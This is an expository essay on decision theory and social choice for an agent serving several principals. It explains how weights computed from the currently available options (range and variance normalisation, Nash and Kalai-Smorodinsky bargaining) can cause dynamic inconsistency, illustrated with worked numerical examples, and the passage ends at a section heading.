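# Dynamic inconsistency in an agent that serves several principals and recomputes their weights as its options change

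## One agent, several principals, and the weights between them

An agent often acts on behalf of more than one person or body, called its principals. A trustee manages a fund for several heirs, and a household robot works for a whole family. When the principals disagree, the agent has to decide how much each one's interests count. Usually, it multiplies each principal's utility by a number called a weight, adds up the products and picks the option with the highest total. Some methods compute these weights from the options currently available, so the weights can change when the options do, and the agent's ranking can change as a result. The agent may then adopt a plan and later abandon it, even though its principals' preferences have not changed and nothing it did not foresee has happened. Economists and philosophers call this dynamic inconsistency.

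Critch and Russell (2017) studied this kind of agent in *Servant of Many Masters*. They had in mind shared machines, such as office software that a team controls jointly or a security system that several companies or nations run together. Most of the theory is older and comes from economics.

### Utility scales and exchange rates

A utility function represents someone's preferences, including preferences between gambles, as numbers. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) gives an example with fruit. If you like bananas best and coconuts least, a banana has utility 1 and a coconut has utility 0. The utility of a strawberry is the probability *s* at which you are indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that yields a banana with probability *s* and a coconut otherwise. If your preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, the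 standard consistency conditions for choice under risk, then the utility of any gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by probability.

Bananas and coconuts were arbitrary endpoints, though. Another pair gives another function, U′ = *k*U + *m* with *k* positive, that represents the same preferences. So your preferences don't determine the scale's zero point or its unit.

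For one principal this freedom is harmless. For two it causes trouble. Take an agent that acts for Ann and Ben and can do one of four things, with the following purely illustrative utilities:

| Option | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 6 |
| b | 5 | 9 |
| c | 0 | 10 |
| d | 4 | 0 |

With Ann's utility first and Ben's second, the options are a = (10, 6), b = (5, 9), c = (0, 10) and d = (4, 0). Adding the two utilities gives a the highest total, 16, against 14 for b, 10 for c and 4 for d. Doubling all of Ben's utilities doesn't change his preferences, even between gambles, but the totals become 22, 23, 20 and 4, so b now has the highest. Moving the zero point doesn't affect the ranking, since adding 100 to each of Ben's utilities raises all four totals by 100.

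Only the units matter, then, and the weights set the exchange rate between them. If Ann's utility carries weight w_A and Ben's carries w_B, the agent will give up one unit of Ann's utility for anything more than w_A/w_B units of Ben's. Neither Ann's preferences nor Ben's determine that ratio.

Perhaps something outside the principals' preferences could set the exchange rate between their utilities. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) starts from an old complaint by the game theorists Luce and Raiffa that "we do not seem to have any 'outside thing'" against which to measure two people's units. It proposes using a common good as that measure. If an extra euro always raises Ann's utility by one unit and Ben's by one unit, whatever else they have, then a difference of five units is worth five euros to each of them. Caradonna and Raines extend the idea from money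 to abstract goods. They also find that several units may qualify and that different units generally lead to different rankings of the options, so someone must choose between the units on further economic or normative grounds. A common measure may therefore narrow down the exchange rate without fully determining it.

### Pareto optimality and the weighted sum

The agent needs no exchange rate to meet the demand that it choose a Pareto optimal option. Call the options open to the agent at a given moment its feasible set. An option is Pareto optimal if every other feasible option that is better for one principal is worse for another. Option d is not Pareto optimal, because b is better for both Ann (5 instead of 4) and Ben (9 instead of 0). The other three options are Pareto optimal, and any move between them makes at least one principal worse off.

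On a graph with Ann's utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical, option c sits at the top left, b lies to its right and slightly lower, a lies further right and lower again, and d is at the bottom. If the agent may also use lotteries, every point on the straight line between two feasible points is feasible too. A set with this property is convex. For example, an even gamble between a and c has expected utilities (5, 8), the point halfway between them. The feasible set here is a filled quadrilateral with the four options as its corners, and the Pareto-optimal points are those on its upper right-hand border, which runs from c through b to a.

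For any fixed pair of weights, points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line that falls from left to right, more steeply the more Ann counts. If this line slides outwards without changing its slope, the last point of the quadrilateral it touches has the highest weighted total. Going from c to b, Ann gains 5 and Ben loses 1; going from b to a, Ann gains 5 and Ben loses 3. The highest total is therefore at c if Ann's weight is less than one fifth of Ben's, at b if her weight is between one fifth and three fifths of his, and at a if it is more than three fifths. It is never at d. At exactly one fifth or three fifths, the line lies along an edge, and all points on that edge tie for the highest total.

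Conversely, an agent that makes a Pareto-optimal choice acts as if it had been maximising some weighted sum, however it arrived at that choice. The region above and to the right of any Pareto-optimal point, where both principals would do better, contains no feasible point. This region and the feasible set are both convex and do not overlap, so a straight line can separate them. The line passes through the Pareto-optimal point and cannot slope upwards, since it would then cut into the region of joint improvement. Its slope therefore corresponds to a pair of non-negative weights, and the point maximises the sum with those weights.

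Convexity is essential here. Suppose b were worth (4, 7) and the agent had no lotteries. No other option would be better for both principals, yet no weights would select b, because beating a would require Ann's weight to be at most one sixth of Ben's, and beating c would require it to be at least three quarters of Ben's. Lotteries remove this exception, because the even gamble between a and c, worth (5, 8), is better than this b for both principals.

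When a weight is zero, an option that maximises the weighted sum may also fail to be Pareto-optimal, as Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) explain in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*. For example, an agent that gives Ben no weight is indifferent between a and an imaginary option worth (10, 2), though a is better for Ben and no worse for Ann. Critch and Russell's version of the result is therefore slightly too strong, because they state it as a full equivalence while allowing zero weights. Requiring strictly positive weights fixes this if the agent has finitely many options and lotteries over them, because the Pareto-optimal points are then exactly the ones that maximise a sum with such weights.

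### Harsanyi's theorem

So far the weights belong to a single feasible set. The economist John Harsanyi proved something stronger. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, was concerned with a society and its members, but the argument carries over to an agent and its principals. In the modern statement by Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, the principals' preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and so do the agent's own. The agent also respects unanimity: it is indifferent where all principals are indifferent, and it prefers one lottery to another if some principal does and none has the opposite preference. It follows that for any utility functions U_A and U_B of the principals and W of the agent, there are positive weights and a constant *k* such that, for every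 lottery *p*,

W(*p*) = w_A U_A(*p*) + w_B U_B(*p*) + *k*.

The same pair of weights now covers every comparison the agent could face.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs almost no mathematics. Two people each receive a fruit, and any combination of fruits is possible. The agent's scale assigns 0 to the outcome where both get their least favourite and 1 to the outcome where both get their favourite. They compare two coin tosses. The first gives both people a middling fruit on heads and their least favourite on tails. The second decides which of the two gets the middling fruit, while the other gets their least favourite. Each person has an even chance of the middling fruit in both tosses, so both people are indifferent between the tosses, and by unanimity the agent must be too. Once the halves cancel in the expected utilities, the value of both people getting the middling fruit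 equals the sum of the values of each getting it alone, which is why the agent's utility is additive. The value of one person getting it alone is that person's own utility for the fruit times a weight. The weight is the value, on the agent's scale, of giving that person their favourite and the other person their least favourite.

The proof derives Ann's weight from how the agent ranks "the best for Ann and the worst for Ben" against gambles in which the two do well or badly together, so the theorem does not help a designer who has yet to decide how the agent should trade Ann off against Ben. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, also observe that Harsanyi establishes the weighted sum without identifying the weights. They add axioms to determine the weights, in one version by reference to the feasible set.

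The weights also have no meaning apart from the scales. Doubling Ben's numbers and using weights of 1 and 1 gives the same weighted totals as keeping the original table and using weights of 1 and 2. Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, remarks that within expected utility theory nobody can separate a person's weight from that person's utility function. According to *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018), this was one of Amartya Sen's main objections to treating the theorem as a foundation for utilitarianism. Once the scales and the agent's ranking are given, the weights are unique if, for each principal, there is a pair of lotteries that all the other principals are indifferent between but that principal is not. The table meets this condition. Ann gets 5 from both b and the even gamble on a and c, while Ben gets 9 from b and 8 from the gamble. Ben also gets 8 from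 a gamble with one chance in three of a and two in three of b, which Ann prefers to the even gamble.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the same events. Mongin and Pivato show that if two people have different tastes and each may have their own probabilities, the theorem's conditions contradict one another unless those probabilities are the same. Ann and Ben share their beliefs here, but Critch and Russell show that principals with different beliefs may have good reason to want weights that shift with the evidence.

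Harsanyi's result is distinct from the geometrical argument, as an exchange on the forum LessWrong shows. *A fungibility theorem* (Nisan, 2013) used the geometrical argument to recommend that anyone who cares about several things should maximise one weighted sum of them. A commenter objected that a procedure could pick a Pareto-optimal outcome from every feasible set and still match no single weighted sum, because different sets may call for different weights. Nisan replied that an agent that has probabilities for the situations ahead and can bind itself makes only one choice, of a policy for its whole future, and that a single pair of weights is enough for that choice. Both points are correct, because the commenter was describing an agent that chooses again in each situation instead of committing to a policy at the start.

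### Plans, decision trees and dynamic inconsistency

A decision tree sets out choices in the order in which they arise. The agent picks the branch at a choice node, while the branch at a chance node is outside its control. A plan, or policy, specifies what the agent will do at every choice node it might reach. Suppose that today the agent can either take d or wait, and that if it waits it can choose tomorrow between a, b and c. There are six plans, since even a plan to take d today must include a choice for tomorrow in case the agent waits, but there are only four outcomes. The feasible set contains all four outcomes at the start and shrinks to a, b and c once the agent has waited, a change that is predictable from the tree.

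The geometry applies to plans as well as to single options. Critch and Russell let the agent choose a plan at random at the start and follow it to the end, which makes the set of expected utilities convex. Every Pareto-optimal plan therefore maximises some weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, as judged at the start.

An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it chooses a plan and later, at a node the plan covered, prefers to depart from it even though nothing unforeseen has happened. Someone who plans to walk if it is dry and take the bus if it rains is not inconsistent when they take the bus in the rain, because that was the plan. An agent with one fixed utility function and one consistent set of probabilities avoids dynamic inconsistency. This follows from Bellman's principle of optimality, a basic result about decisions made in stages, which implies that the rest of the agent's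 best plan is still the best thing to do at every node it had some chance of reaching.

The familiar human cases come from preferences that do not fit this description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a saver whose preferences reverse over time. She always intends to put money aside for retirement but, as each payday approaches, prefers one more small indulgence. The entry also takes an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which Abraham's values do not change but he cannot rank obeying God against saving his son. He may therefore reasonably set out for the mountain and reasonably turn back at the foot of it. By then he has damaged his son's trust for nothing, and he would have done better to stay at home.

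For an agent with several principals, it matters what has changed between making a plan and carrying it out. Its options may have changed because an offer has lapsed, a new one has turned up, or an earlier choice has closed off part of the tree. Its information may have changed, so that the same action now has different expected utilities for Ann and for Ben. Or Ann and Ben may themselves want different things now, and may want the new ranking. That last possibility raises separate problems, so their tastes stay constant from here on. Suppose the agent ranks options by a weighted sum, has learned nothing new about a or b, and preferred a yesterday but prefers b today. Ann's and Ben's columns in the table have not changed, so the ratio of Ann's weight to Ben's must have fallen from above three fifths to below it.

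## How weights are computed from the available options

If the ratio of Ann's weight to Ben's changes while their utilities stay the same, the agent must be computing that ratio from something besides their preferences. The rules below use the options currently open to the agent, and the bargaining rules also use what each principal gets if they fail to agree. All of these rules are scale invariant, so if someone doubles all of Ben's utilities, Ben's weight halves and the agent's choice stays the same. Designers find these rules attractive because the agent never has to know how Ann's units compare with Ben's.

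### Rescaling each utility by its spread

Range normalisation is the simplest method. The agent gives each principal a weight of 1/(best − worst), where best and worst are that principal's highest and lowest utilities among the feasible options. Among the options a = (10, 6), b = (5, 9), c = (0, 10) and d = (4, 0), both Ann's and Ben's utilities run from 0 to 10. Each gets a weight of 1/10, and the agent picks a.

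Mean-to-best normalisation uses the mean utility in place of the worst, so each principal's weight is 1/(best − mean). Ann's four utilities average 4.75, which is 5.25 below her best. Ben's average 6.25, which is 3.75 below his. The ratio of Ann's weight to Ben's is therefore 3.75/5.25, or about 0.71. This is still above 0.6, the ratio at which a and b tie, so the agent again picks a.

Variance normalisation uses all the options. For each principal, the agent squares each option's distance from that principal's average and averages the squares to get the variance. The principal's weight is 1 divided by the square root of the variance, which is the standard deviation. Ann's standard deviation is about 3.56 and Ben's about 3.90, so the ratio of Ann's weight to Ben's is 1.09 and the agent again chooses option a.

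Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, study this whole family of methods. They mostly consider someone who is unsure which moral theory is correct, but the same mathematics applies to principals. They distinguish narrow versions, which use only the options in the present decision, from broad versions, which use one scale for all the decisions the agent might face. Only the narrow versions respond when the present options change, and this section is about those.

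To decide which statistic to divide by, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues start from the idea that parties with equal standing should have "equal say". They represent each option as an axis and each principal's utility function as a point. A principal who is indifferent between all the options lies on the diagonal, where all coordinates are equal, and has no influence on the choice, so distance from the diagonal can measure influence. Straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence means variance normalisation. If distance is instead the largest difference on any single axis, it equals half the range, and equal influence means range normalisation. Mean-to-best normalisation does not correspond to a distance of this sort.

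Their other argument uses ideas from the theory of voting power. Suppose you give one party slightly more support, knowing nothing about what the other parties want. Under some fairly strong assumptions about this ignorance, only variance normalisation makes the expected improvement in the decision, judged by that party's own standards, the same for every party. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively settle on variance because both arguments support it.

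They also give a counterexample to range normalisation. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a view on which lying is absolutely wrong. Range normalisation makes one lie as bad on the absolutist view as the ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so she is not allowed to lie to a murderer to save her family. The same would happen with a principal who sorts all options into fine and terrible. Such a principal has its full range at stake in nearly every choice between the two groups, while a principal with a few extreme options and many middling ones rarely has more than a small part of its range at stake.

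### The two bargaining solutions

The bargaining rules also need a disagreement point. John Nash proposed the best-known bargaining rule in 1950. Among the feasible points that leave everyone at least as well off as the disagreement point, it selects the one with the largest product of individual gains over that point.

In an example from *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008), the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over the tariff *t*, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union. If the talks fail, both get 0. If the Union's utility from an agreement is 1 − *t* and the candidate's is √*t*, the product (1 − *t*)√*t* is largest at *t* = 1/3, where the Union gets 2/3 and the candidate about 0.58.

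The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, depends on each side's aspiration, which is the most it could get without pushing the other below the disagreement point. The solution is the best feasible point at which both sides get the same fraction of the gain they aspire to. Geometrically, you draw a line from the disagreement point to the point where both aspirations would be met and stop where it leaves the feasible set. In the tariff example, both aspirations are 1, so the utilities must be equal, which happens at a tariff of about 0.38, with 0.62 for each side.

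Nash proved that his solution is the only one that is Pareto optimal, symmetric (it treats interchangeable parties alike), scale invariant and contraction independent. Contraction independence means that if options other than the agreed one disappear and the disagreement point hasn't moved, the parties keep their agreement. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced this property with a monotonicity condition, which says that new options should not hurt a party if they leave the other parties' aspirations unchanged.

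Not all bargaining solutions are scale-invariant. Kıbrıs describes an egalitarian solution, which equalises the two sides' gains. In a tariff negotiation where both sides have linear utilities, it yields a tariff of 1/2, but doubling the Union's utilities raises the tariff to 2/3. An agent using this solution would need to know that its principals' utilities are in comparable units.

The disagreement point guarantees each principal a minimum payoff, which the spread-based rules do not. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives an example in which two players each choose between two actions. If they don't cooperate, both get 0. Payoffs across the four combinations of actions have the same variance for both players, so variance normalisation gives the players equal weights. The combination with the highest total is worth −1 to one player and 3 to the other,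 so the first player would do better to refuse the arrangement. Treutlein wants a compromise that each party would join willingly, and considers this a decisive reason to prefer bargaining solutions. It matters less for an agent whose principals cannot opt out.

### Reading the weights off the frontier

A bargaining solution is a point without weights attached, but like any Pareto-optimal point of a convex feasible set, it maximises some weighted sum of utilities. The slope of the frontier at that point gives the weights. If Ben loses *s* units there when Ann gains one more, her weight is *s* times his.

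In the tariff example, the Union's utility along the frontier is 1 − *u*², where *u* is the candidate's utility. A small increase in *u* therefore reduces the Union's utility by about 2*u* times as much. At the Nash solution *u* is 0.577, so the candidate's weight is about 1.15 times the Union's. At the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution *u* is 0.618 and the ratio is about 1.24. An agent that maximizes the weighted sum of the two utilities, using either pair of weights, would choose the same tariff as the corresponding bargaining solution.

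For the Nash solution, the weights can be computed directly from Ann's gain, g_A, and Ben's gain, g_B. A small move along the frontier that changes Ann's utility by Δ_A and Ben's by Δ_B changes the product of the gains by approximately g_B Δ_A + g_A Δ_B. At a smooth maximum this change is zero, which is also the condition for maximising a weighted sum of their utilities with weights in the ratio g_B to g_A. Each principal's weight is therefore proportional to 1/gain. In the tariff example the gains are 0.667 and 0.577, and their ratio is 1.15, as before. The Nash solution resembles dividing each principal's utility by their gain, except that the gains depend on the outcome, so the agent has to find the weights and the outcome together. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has no such formula, so its weights have to be found from the slope of the frontier.

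Treutlein points out that the weights are unique where the frontier is smooth but not where it has a kink, as Ann and Ben's does at b. If disagreement would give them (2, 8), the Nash solution is b, with gains of 3 and 1. The shortcut gives a weight ratio of 1/3, but any ratio between 1/5 and 3/5 would also lead to b.

Straight edges cause the opposite problem. If the disagreement point is (2, 6) instead, the Nash solution is (6, 8.4), a lottery that picks a with probability 1/5 and b with probability 4/5. The ratio of the weights there is 3/5, so all the points between a and b have the same weighted sum. An agent that recorded only the weights could not recover (6, 8.4) from them.

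### Which changes move the weights

The table shows what happens to the weights when the agent recomputes them after a single change. "Moves" means that the weights generally change, though with particular numbers the effects can cancel out.

| Rule | Losing an option that is worst for one principal and best for none | Losing one principal's best option | Listing an option more than once | Moving the disagreement point |
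|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Moves | Moves | No effect | No effect |
| Mean-to-best | Moves | Moves | Moves | No effect |
| Variance | Moves | Moves | Moves | No effect |
| Nash | No effect, unless the solution used that option | No effect, unless the solution used that option | No effect | Moves |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | No effect, unless the solution used that option | Moves | No effect | Moves |

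Option d illustrates the first column of changes. It is Ben's worst option and nobody's favourite, and no sensible agent would choose it. But removing it narrows the range of Ben's utilities from 0–10 to 6–10. Under range normalisation, this raises his weight from 0.1 to 0.25 and lowers the ratio of Ann's weight to his from 1 to 0.4, which is enough to change the agent's choice.

The two bargaining solutions respond differently when a principal's best option is removed. Suppose, to continue the tariff example, that a new treaty caps the tariff at 1/2, which rules out only tariffs that neither solution had selected. The Nash solution stays at 1/3 by contraction independence, because that tariff is still available. But the candidate's aspiration falls from 1 to 0.71, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky tariff falls from 0.38 to about 0.27 and the candidate's relative weight falls from 1.24 to 1.04.

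Duplicates are a stranger case, because they can change the agent's choice without adding a new alternative. Suppose there are three options, a, b and c, under mean-to-best normalisation. Ann's utilities are 10, 5 and 0, with a mean of 5, so her best is 5 above the mean. Ben's are 6, 9 and 10, with a mean of 8.33, so his best is 1.67 above it. The ratio of Ann's weight to Ben's is 1/3, and the agent chooses b. If a is listed twice, the ratio is 3/5 and a and b tie. If a is listed three times, perhaps because three identical suppliers offer it, the means become 7 and 7.4, the distances to the best become 3 and 2.6, and the ratio rises to 0.87. The agent then chooses a. The extra copies bring the mean closer to Ann's best and further from Ben's, which raises her weight and lowers his.

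An obvious repair is to have the three copies of *a* share the probability that a single copy would have had in the average. This works, but someone must then decide which options count as copies and how much probability to give to options that are nearly the same. Range normalisation avoids these decisions because repeating a number on a list doesn't change the list's highest or lowest number.

### Armstrong's comparison

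In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong describes the results of his work on these questions with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill. The post compares five rules: the three above, a counterpart to mean-to-best that uses the distance from the worst option to the mean, and one that divides by the average difference between two options drawn at random. The options are the agent's deterministic policies, which involve no randomising.

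| Property | Range | Mean-to-best | Mean-to-worst | Variance | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weight if a principal's preferences are reversed | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unaffected by duplicates | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Unaffected by irrelevant information | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Ben illustrates the first property. With a, b and c available, his best option is 1.67 above the mean, so his weight under mean-to-best is 1/1.67, or 0.6. If his tastes were exactly reversed, his best option would be 2.33 above the mean and his weight would be 0.43. It is hard to see why someone who singles out one option as bad should get more weight than someone who singles it out as good.

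The third property concerns facts that no principal cares about. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent faces a choice that matters only to Ann or one that matters only to Ben. Suppose also that whenever the agent faces Ben's choice, it sees whether a form is in blue or black ink, each equally likely. A policy can now prescribe a different action for each colour. Most policies then mix good and bad actions for Ben, so their expected utilities for him are closer together. The variance of those utilities halves, which raises his weight under variance normalisation by a factor of √2, or about 41%. His best, worst and mean expected utilities don't change. Armstrong calls this failure "a big worry", and it does seem to be a problem for the rule that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour.

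Range normalisation has all three properties, but Armstrong regards it as the crudest of the five and prefers mean-to-best. Mean-to-best uses the distance from a random policy to the best one, which is the distance an agent with a single goal is meant to cover. It isn't clear why the worst policy should matter at all, and letting it matter may invite extortion.

Armstrong also claims, more broadly, that every normalisation that leads to Pareto-optimal outcomes without making one party a dictator violates independence of irrelevant alternatives and is vulnerable to lying. The post makes no exception for collective normalisations, in which one party's weight may depend on the other parties' utilities. Armstrong counts the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions among these.

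The part about irrelevant alternatives is false without further assumptions. An agent that gives Ann and Ben a weight of 1 each, on the scales in the table of options, ranks a above b whatever happens to c and d. To exclude this agent, the weights must depend only on preferences, so that doubling Ben's numbers makes no difference. The rule must also cover every possible combination of preferences over at least three options, because for a single known combination a designer could pick an exchange rate and keep it.

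With those assumptions, whether the claim is correct depends on what "independent" means. The economist Kenneth Arrow used it to mean that the agent's ranking of two options may depend only on how the principals rank those two. He proved that when there are three or more options, any ranking rule that meets this condition and respects unanimity is dictatorial. Arrow allowed for all possible rankings, and expected-utility preferences are a narrower class, but *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) cites a theorem by Amartya Sen that extends the result to them. The claim is therefore correct in Arrow's sense.

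The Nash solution satisfies contraction independence, also called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", while being Pareto optimal, symmetric and scale invariant. Arrow's theorem does not rule this out because the solution also uses the disagreement point. If disagreement gives (4, 0), the products of gains are 36 for a and 9 for b, so a ranks higher. If disagreement gives (2, 6), the products are 0 and 9, so b ranks higher. The comparison between a and b therefore still depends on a third outcome, but only on that one, and it may well stay fixed when other options vanish.

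Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove directly, without Arrow's theorem, that narrow rules based on spread can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose three parties have 40%, 30% and 30% of the say. The first ranks z over y over x, the second x over z over y, and the third y over x over z. When only two options are available, every such rule scales each party's difference between them to the same size, so the agent prefers the option whose supporters have the larger combined share. It therefore prefers y to x with 70%, z to y with 70%, and x to z with 60%.

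Kıbrıs shows that the Nash solution also lets a party gain by lying about its utility. If both sides in the tariff talks have square-root utilities, the tariff is 1/2. If the candidate pretends its utility is linear, and so appears less averse to risk, the tariff rises to 2/3.

### Relative utilitarianism

Range normalisation has the most developed theory. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) weaken Arrow's axioms and prove that one rule satisfies the weakened axioms. The rule rescales each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 and adds the results. They mainly give up the part of Arrow's independence condition that prevents society from responding to changes in the intensity of people's preferences.

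The axioms apply to a fixed set of alternatives. They restrict how the social ranking may change when people's preferences over that set change, but include no condition on what should happen when the set itself shrinks or grows. This is easy to see in the simplified version by Börgers and Choo, where a planner can raise one person's chance of getting their favourite alternative rather than their least favourite by lowering another person's. Relative utilitarianism always trades these chances one for one. It follows from three axioms: the rate of exchange between two people depends only on those two people's preferences, everyone counts alike, and the rate stays the same if people change their minds only about redundant alternatives, which are those that everyone regards as equivalent to some lottery over the others.

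An option worth (5, 8) would be redundant for Ann and Ben because it is equivalent to an even gamble on a and c. Option d is not redundant, since every lottery over a, b and c is better for Ben. The theorem therefore supports neither rescaling Ben's utility after d is removed nor leaving it unchanged. An agent that reapplies range normalisation to each feasible set is using the formula of relative utilitarianism outside the setting in which the proofs hold.

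Börgers and Choo found errors in an earlier axiomatisation by Dhillon alone, and their own result requires at least three people and more than six times as many alternatives as people. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, need only Harsanyi's framework and one extra axiom. Under this axiom, society should be indifferent between two lotteries if two people have opposite and equally strong preferences between them and everyone else is indifferent. They measure strength on a scale from 0 for each person's worst alternative in a finite set to 1 for their best, and they acknowledge that treating this as the right measure is a normative judgement.

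### Why let the options set the weights?

The main argument for computing weights from the available options is that preferences provide no other basis for them. Utilities are derived from preferences over gambles, so the strength of Ben's preference for c over b can be measured only relative to a third option. For him, the difference in utility between b and c is a tenth of the difference between d and c. Dhillon and Mertens open with a quotation that draws the general conclusion that Arrow's independence condition must be dropped if comparisons between people are to rest on their preferences. Schlag (2023) takes a similar view and relaxes Arrow's axioms so that a "context" can determine which alternatives matter, whether or not they are on the menu.

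This is a good argument for using some set of options, but not necessarily the current one. The case for the current set is largely practical. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that a narrow rule is much easier to apply, because the agent only has to compare an option with the others currently available, not with every option it might ever face.

The alternative is to bring in a comparison from outside. In the discussion below Armstrong's post, one commenter suggests giving a dollar the same value for every party, much as Caradonna and Raines do with a common good. The agent's behaviour would then not depend on remote possibilities such as the worst policy it could conceivably follow. The commenter notes that this method can give absurd results for a party that hardly cares about dollars, and suggests using a broad basket of resources instead.

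A narrow rule ignores how much each party has at stake. Suppose only b and c are left. Ann would lose 5 by moving from b to c, half of her original range, and Ben would gain 1, a tenth of his. Range normalisation rescales both differences to 1, so the agent is indifferent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider this a more serious objection to narrow rules than the cycles, because some decisions plainly matter more to one party than to another.

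## When an option disappears

Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, identifies new information and changing opportunities as the two sources of inconsistency over time for someone whose choices depend on context. Losing an option is the simplest change of opportunity. Nobody learns anything about the other options, nobody's tastes change, and the option the agent had planned to take can still be available.

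### Losing an option nobody wanted

Ann and Ben's agent starts with the options a = (10, 6), b = (5, 9), c = (0, 10) and d = (4, 0), and uses range normalisation. The table gives each option's score before and after d drops out, with Ann's rescaled utility first and Ben's second.

| Option | With d available | After d has gone |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6 | 1.0 + 0 = 1.0 |
| b | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25 |
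| c | 0 + 1.0 = 1.0 | 0 + 1.0 = 1.0 |
| d | 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 | – |

The agent plans to take a but takes b once d disappears, even though a is still available and b is better than d for both Ann and Ben. The choice changes because d set the bottom of Ben's range, which runs from 0 to 10 with d and from 6 to 10 without it. If the agent moves from b to a, Ben loses 3 units, which is 0.3 of his range before d disappears and 0.75 afterward. Ann gains 5 units from the same move, which is 0.5 of her range in both cases. Her gain therefore outweighs Ben's loss only while d is available.

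As before, a beats b only if w_A/w_B is greater than 3/5, which is Ben's loss divided by Ann's gain. Under range normalisation w_A/w_B equals Ben's range divided by Ann's, so it falls from 1 to 0.4. More generally, suppose that option p is better than option q for Ann by Δ_A and worse for Ben by Δ_B. The agent prefers p to q exactly when

(Ben's range)/(Ann's range) > Δ_B/Δ_A.

The right-hand side depends only on p and q, but the left-hand side depends on the other feasible options. The preference between p and q reverses when losing a third option changes which side is larger.

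The condition also determines which unwanted options matter. When Ann's range is 10, a wins only if Ben's range is more than 6, which requires an option on the menu worth less than 4 to him. Ann's utility for that option makes no difference as long as it is between 0 and 10. The worse the option is for Ben, the less his interests count. If d were worth −90 to him, his range would be 100 and Ann's weight would be ten times his.

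The other rules based on spread also switch from a to b when d drops out. The ratio of Ann's weight to Ben's falls from 0.71 to 0.33 under mean-to-best normalisation and from 1.09 to 0.42 under variance normalisation.

### When the plan itself closes off the option

Option d may also disappear because the agent gives it up. In the earlier tree, the agent can take d today, or wait and choose between a, b and c tomorrow. The options might be holidays, with d a camping trip. The agent's best plan today is to wait and then book a. Waiting is the only way to get a, but it also means giving up d. Once d is gone, the agent ranks b first and no longer has a reason to book a as planned.

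The agent could have worked all this out from the decision tree, and nothing outside the tree has interfered. It could not have reached *a* by another route, because every plan that ends in *a* passes up *d*. It can adopt the plan "wait, then *a*", but it will not complete that plan unless something binds it.

This isn't yet a Pareto loss, because option b is Pareto optimal. Ann may fairly complain if the agent told her to expect option a. It is less clear that the principals as a group have a complaint, unless somebody can exploit the switch.

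Each time an agent takes a branch in a decision tree, it gives up the options on the other branches, so its feasible set routinely shrinks as it acts. If no new options appear, each principal's range can only shrink or stay the same, and there is no reason to expect Ann's and Ben's ranges to shrink at the same rate.

### Contraction consistency

The agent has violated contraction consistency, or property α, which is the general form of Nash's contraction independence, without the clause about disagreement points. Property α is usually associated with Amartya Sen, though *Extending rational choice behavior* (2017) credits it to Chernoff. A companion condition, property γ, requires that an option chosen from each of two sets also be chosen from the two combined. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) recounts Sen's result that choices satisfy both conditions exactly when a single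 preference relation can account for them. An agent that picks a from all four options and b from a, b and c violates property α, so no fixed ranking of the options would produce its behaviour.

Violations are not always mistakes. Peitler and Schlag repeat Sen's example of a fruit basket at dinner. You might take an apple if there are two, but leave the last one. One reply is that taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, and that the inconsistency goes away once you describe both acts fully.

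This reply is hard to use in defense of Ann and Ben's agent. Their utilities are supposed to include everything that either of them cares about in a and b, and those utilities don't change when d disappears, so only the standard for a fair compromise could have changed. Peitler and Schlag believe that this standard does depend on the menu in some settings, notably bargaining, where fairness is relative to what the parties can achieve. But they also think that a fair bargain should disregard alternatives that one side would never accept. If Ben can refuse d and do better than 0 without an agreement, then by their reasoning the loss of d shouldn't matter. Their proposed bargaining rule would ignore the loss, because it measures each side's utility from the disagreement point up to that side's aspiration. For policymakers who make a series of decisions, they see an advantage in a scale based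 on all possible alternatives, feasible or not, because it keeps the decisions consistent over time.

Peitler and Schlag also show that range normalisation is not unusual in this respect. They separate two demands that Arrow combined. The first is that the ranking of options on the menu should not depend on anyone's preferences about alternatives off the menu. The second, menu independence, is that removing options from the menu should not change the ranking of the rest. Range normalisation over the current options meets the first demand but violates the second, while range normalisation over a fixed set of all possible alternatives meets the second but violates the first. No rule can meet both and also satisfy the axioms of expected utility, respect unanimity, treat the principals alike and work for every combination of preferences.

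An agent that meets those other conditions and uses only preferences over its current options must, for some principals, change how it ranks the remaining options when one disappears.

### The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions on a shrinking set

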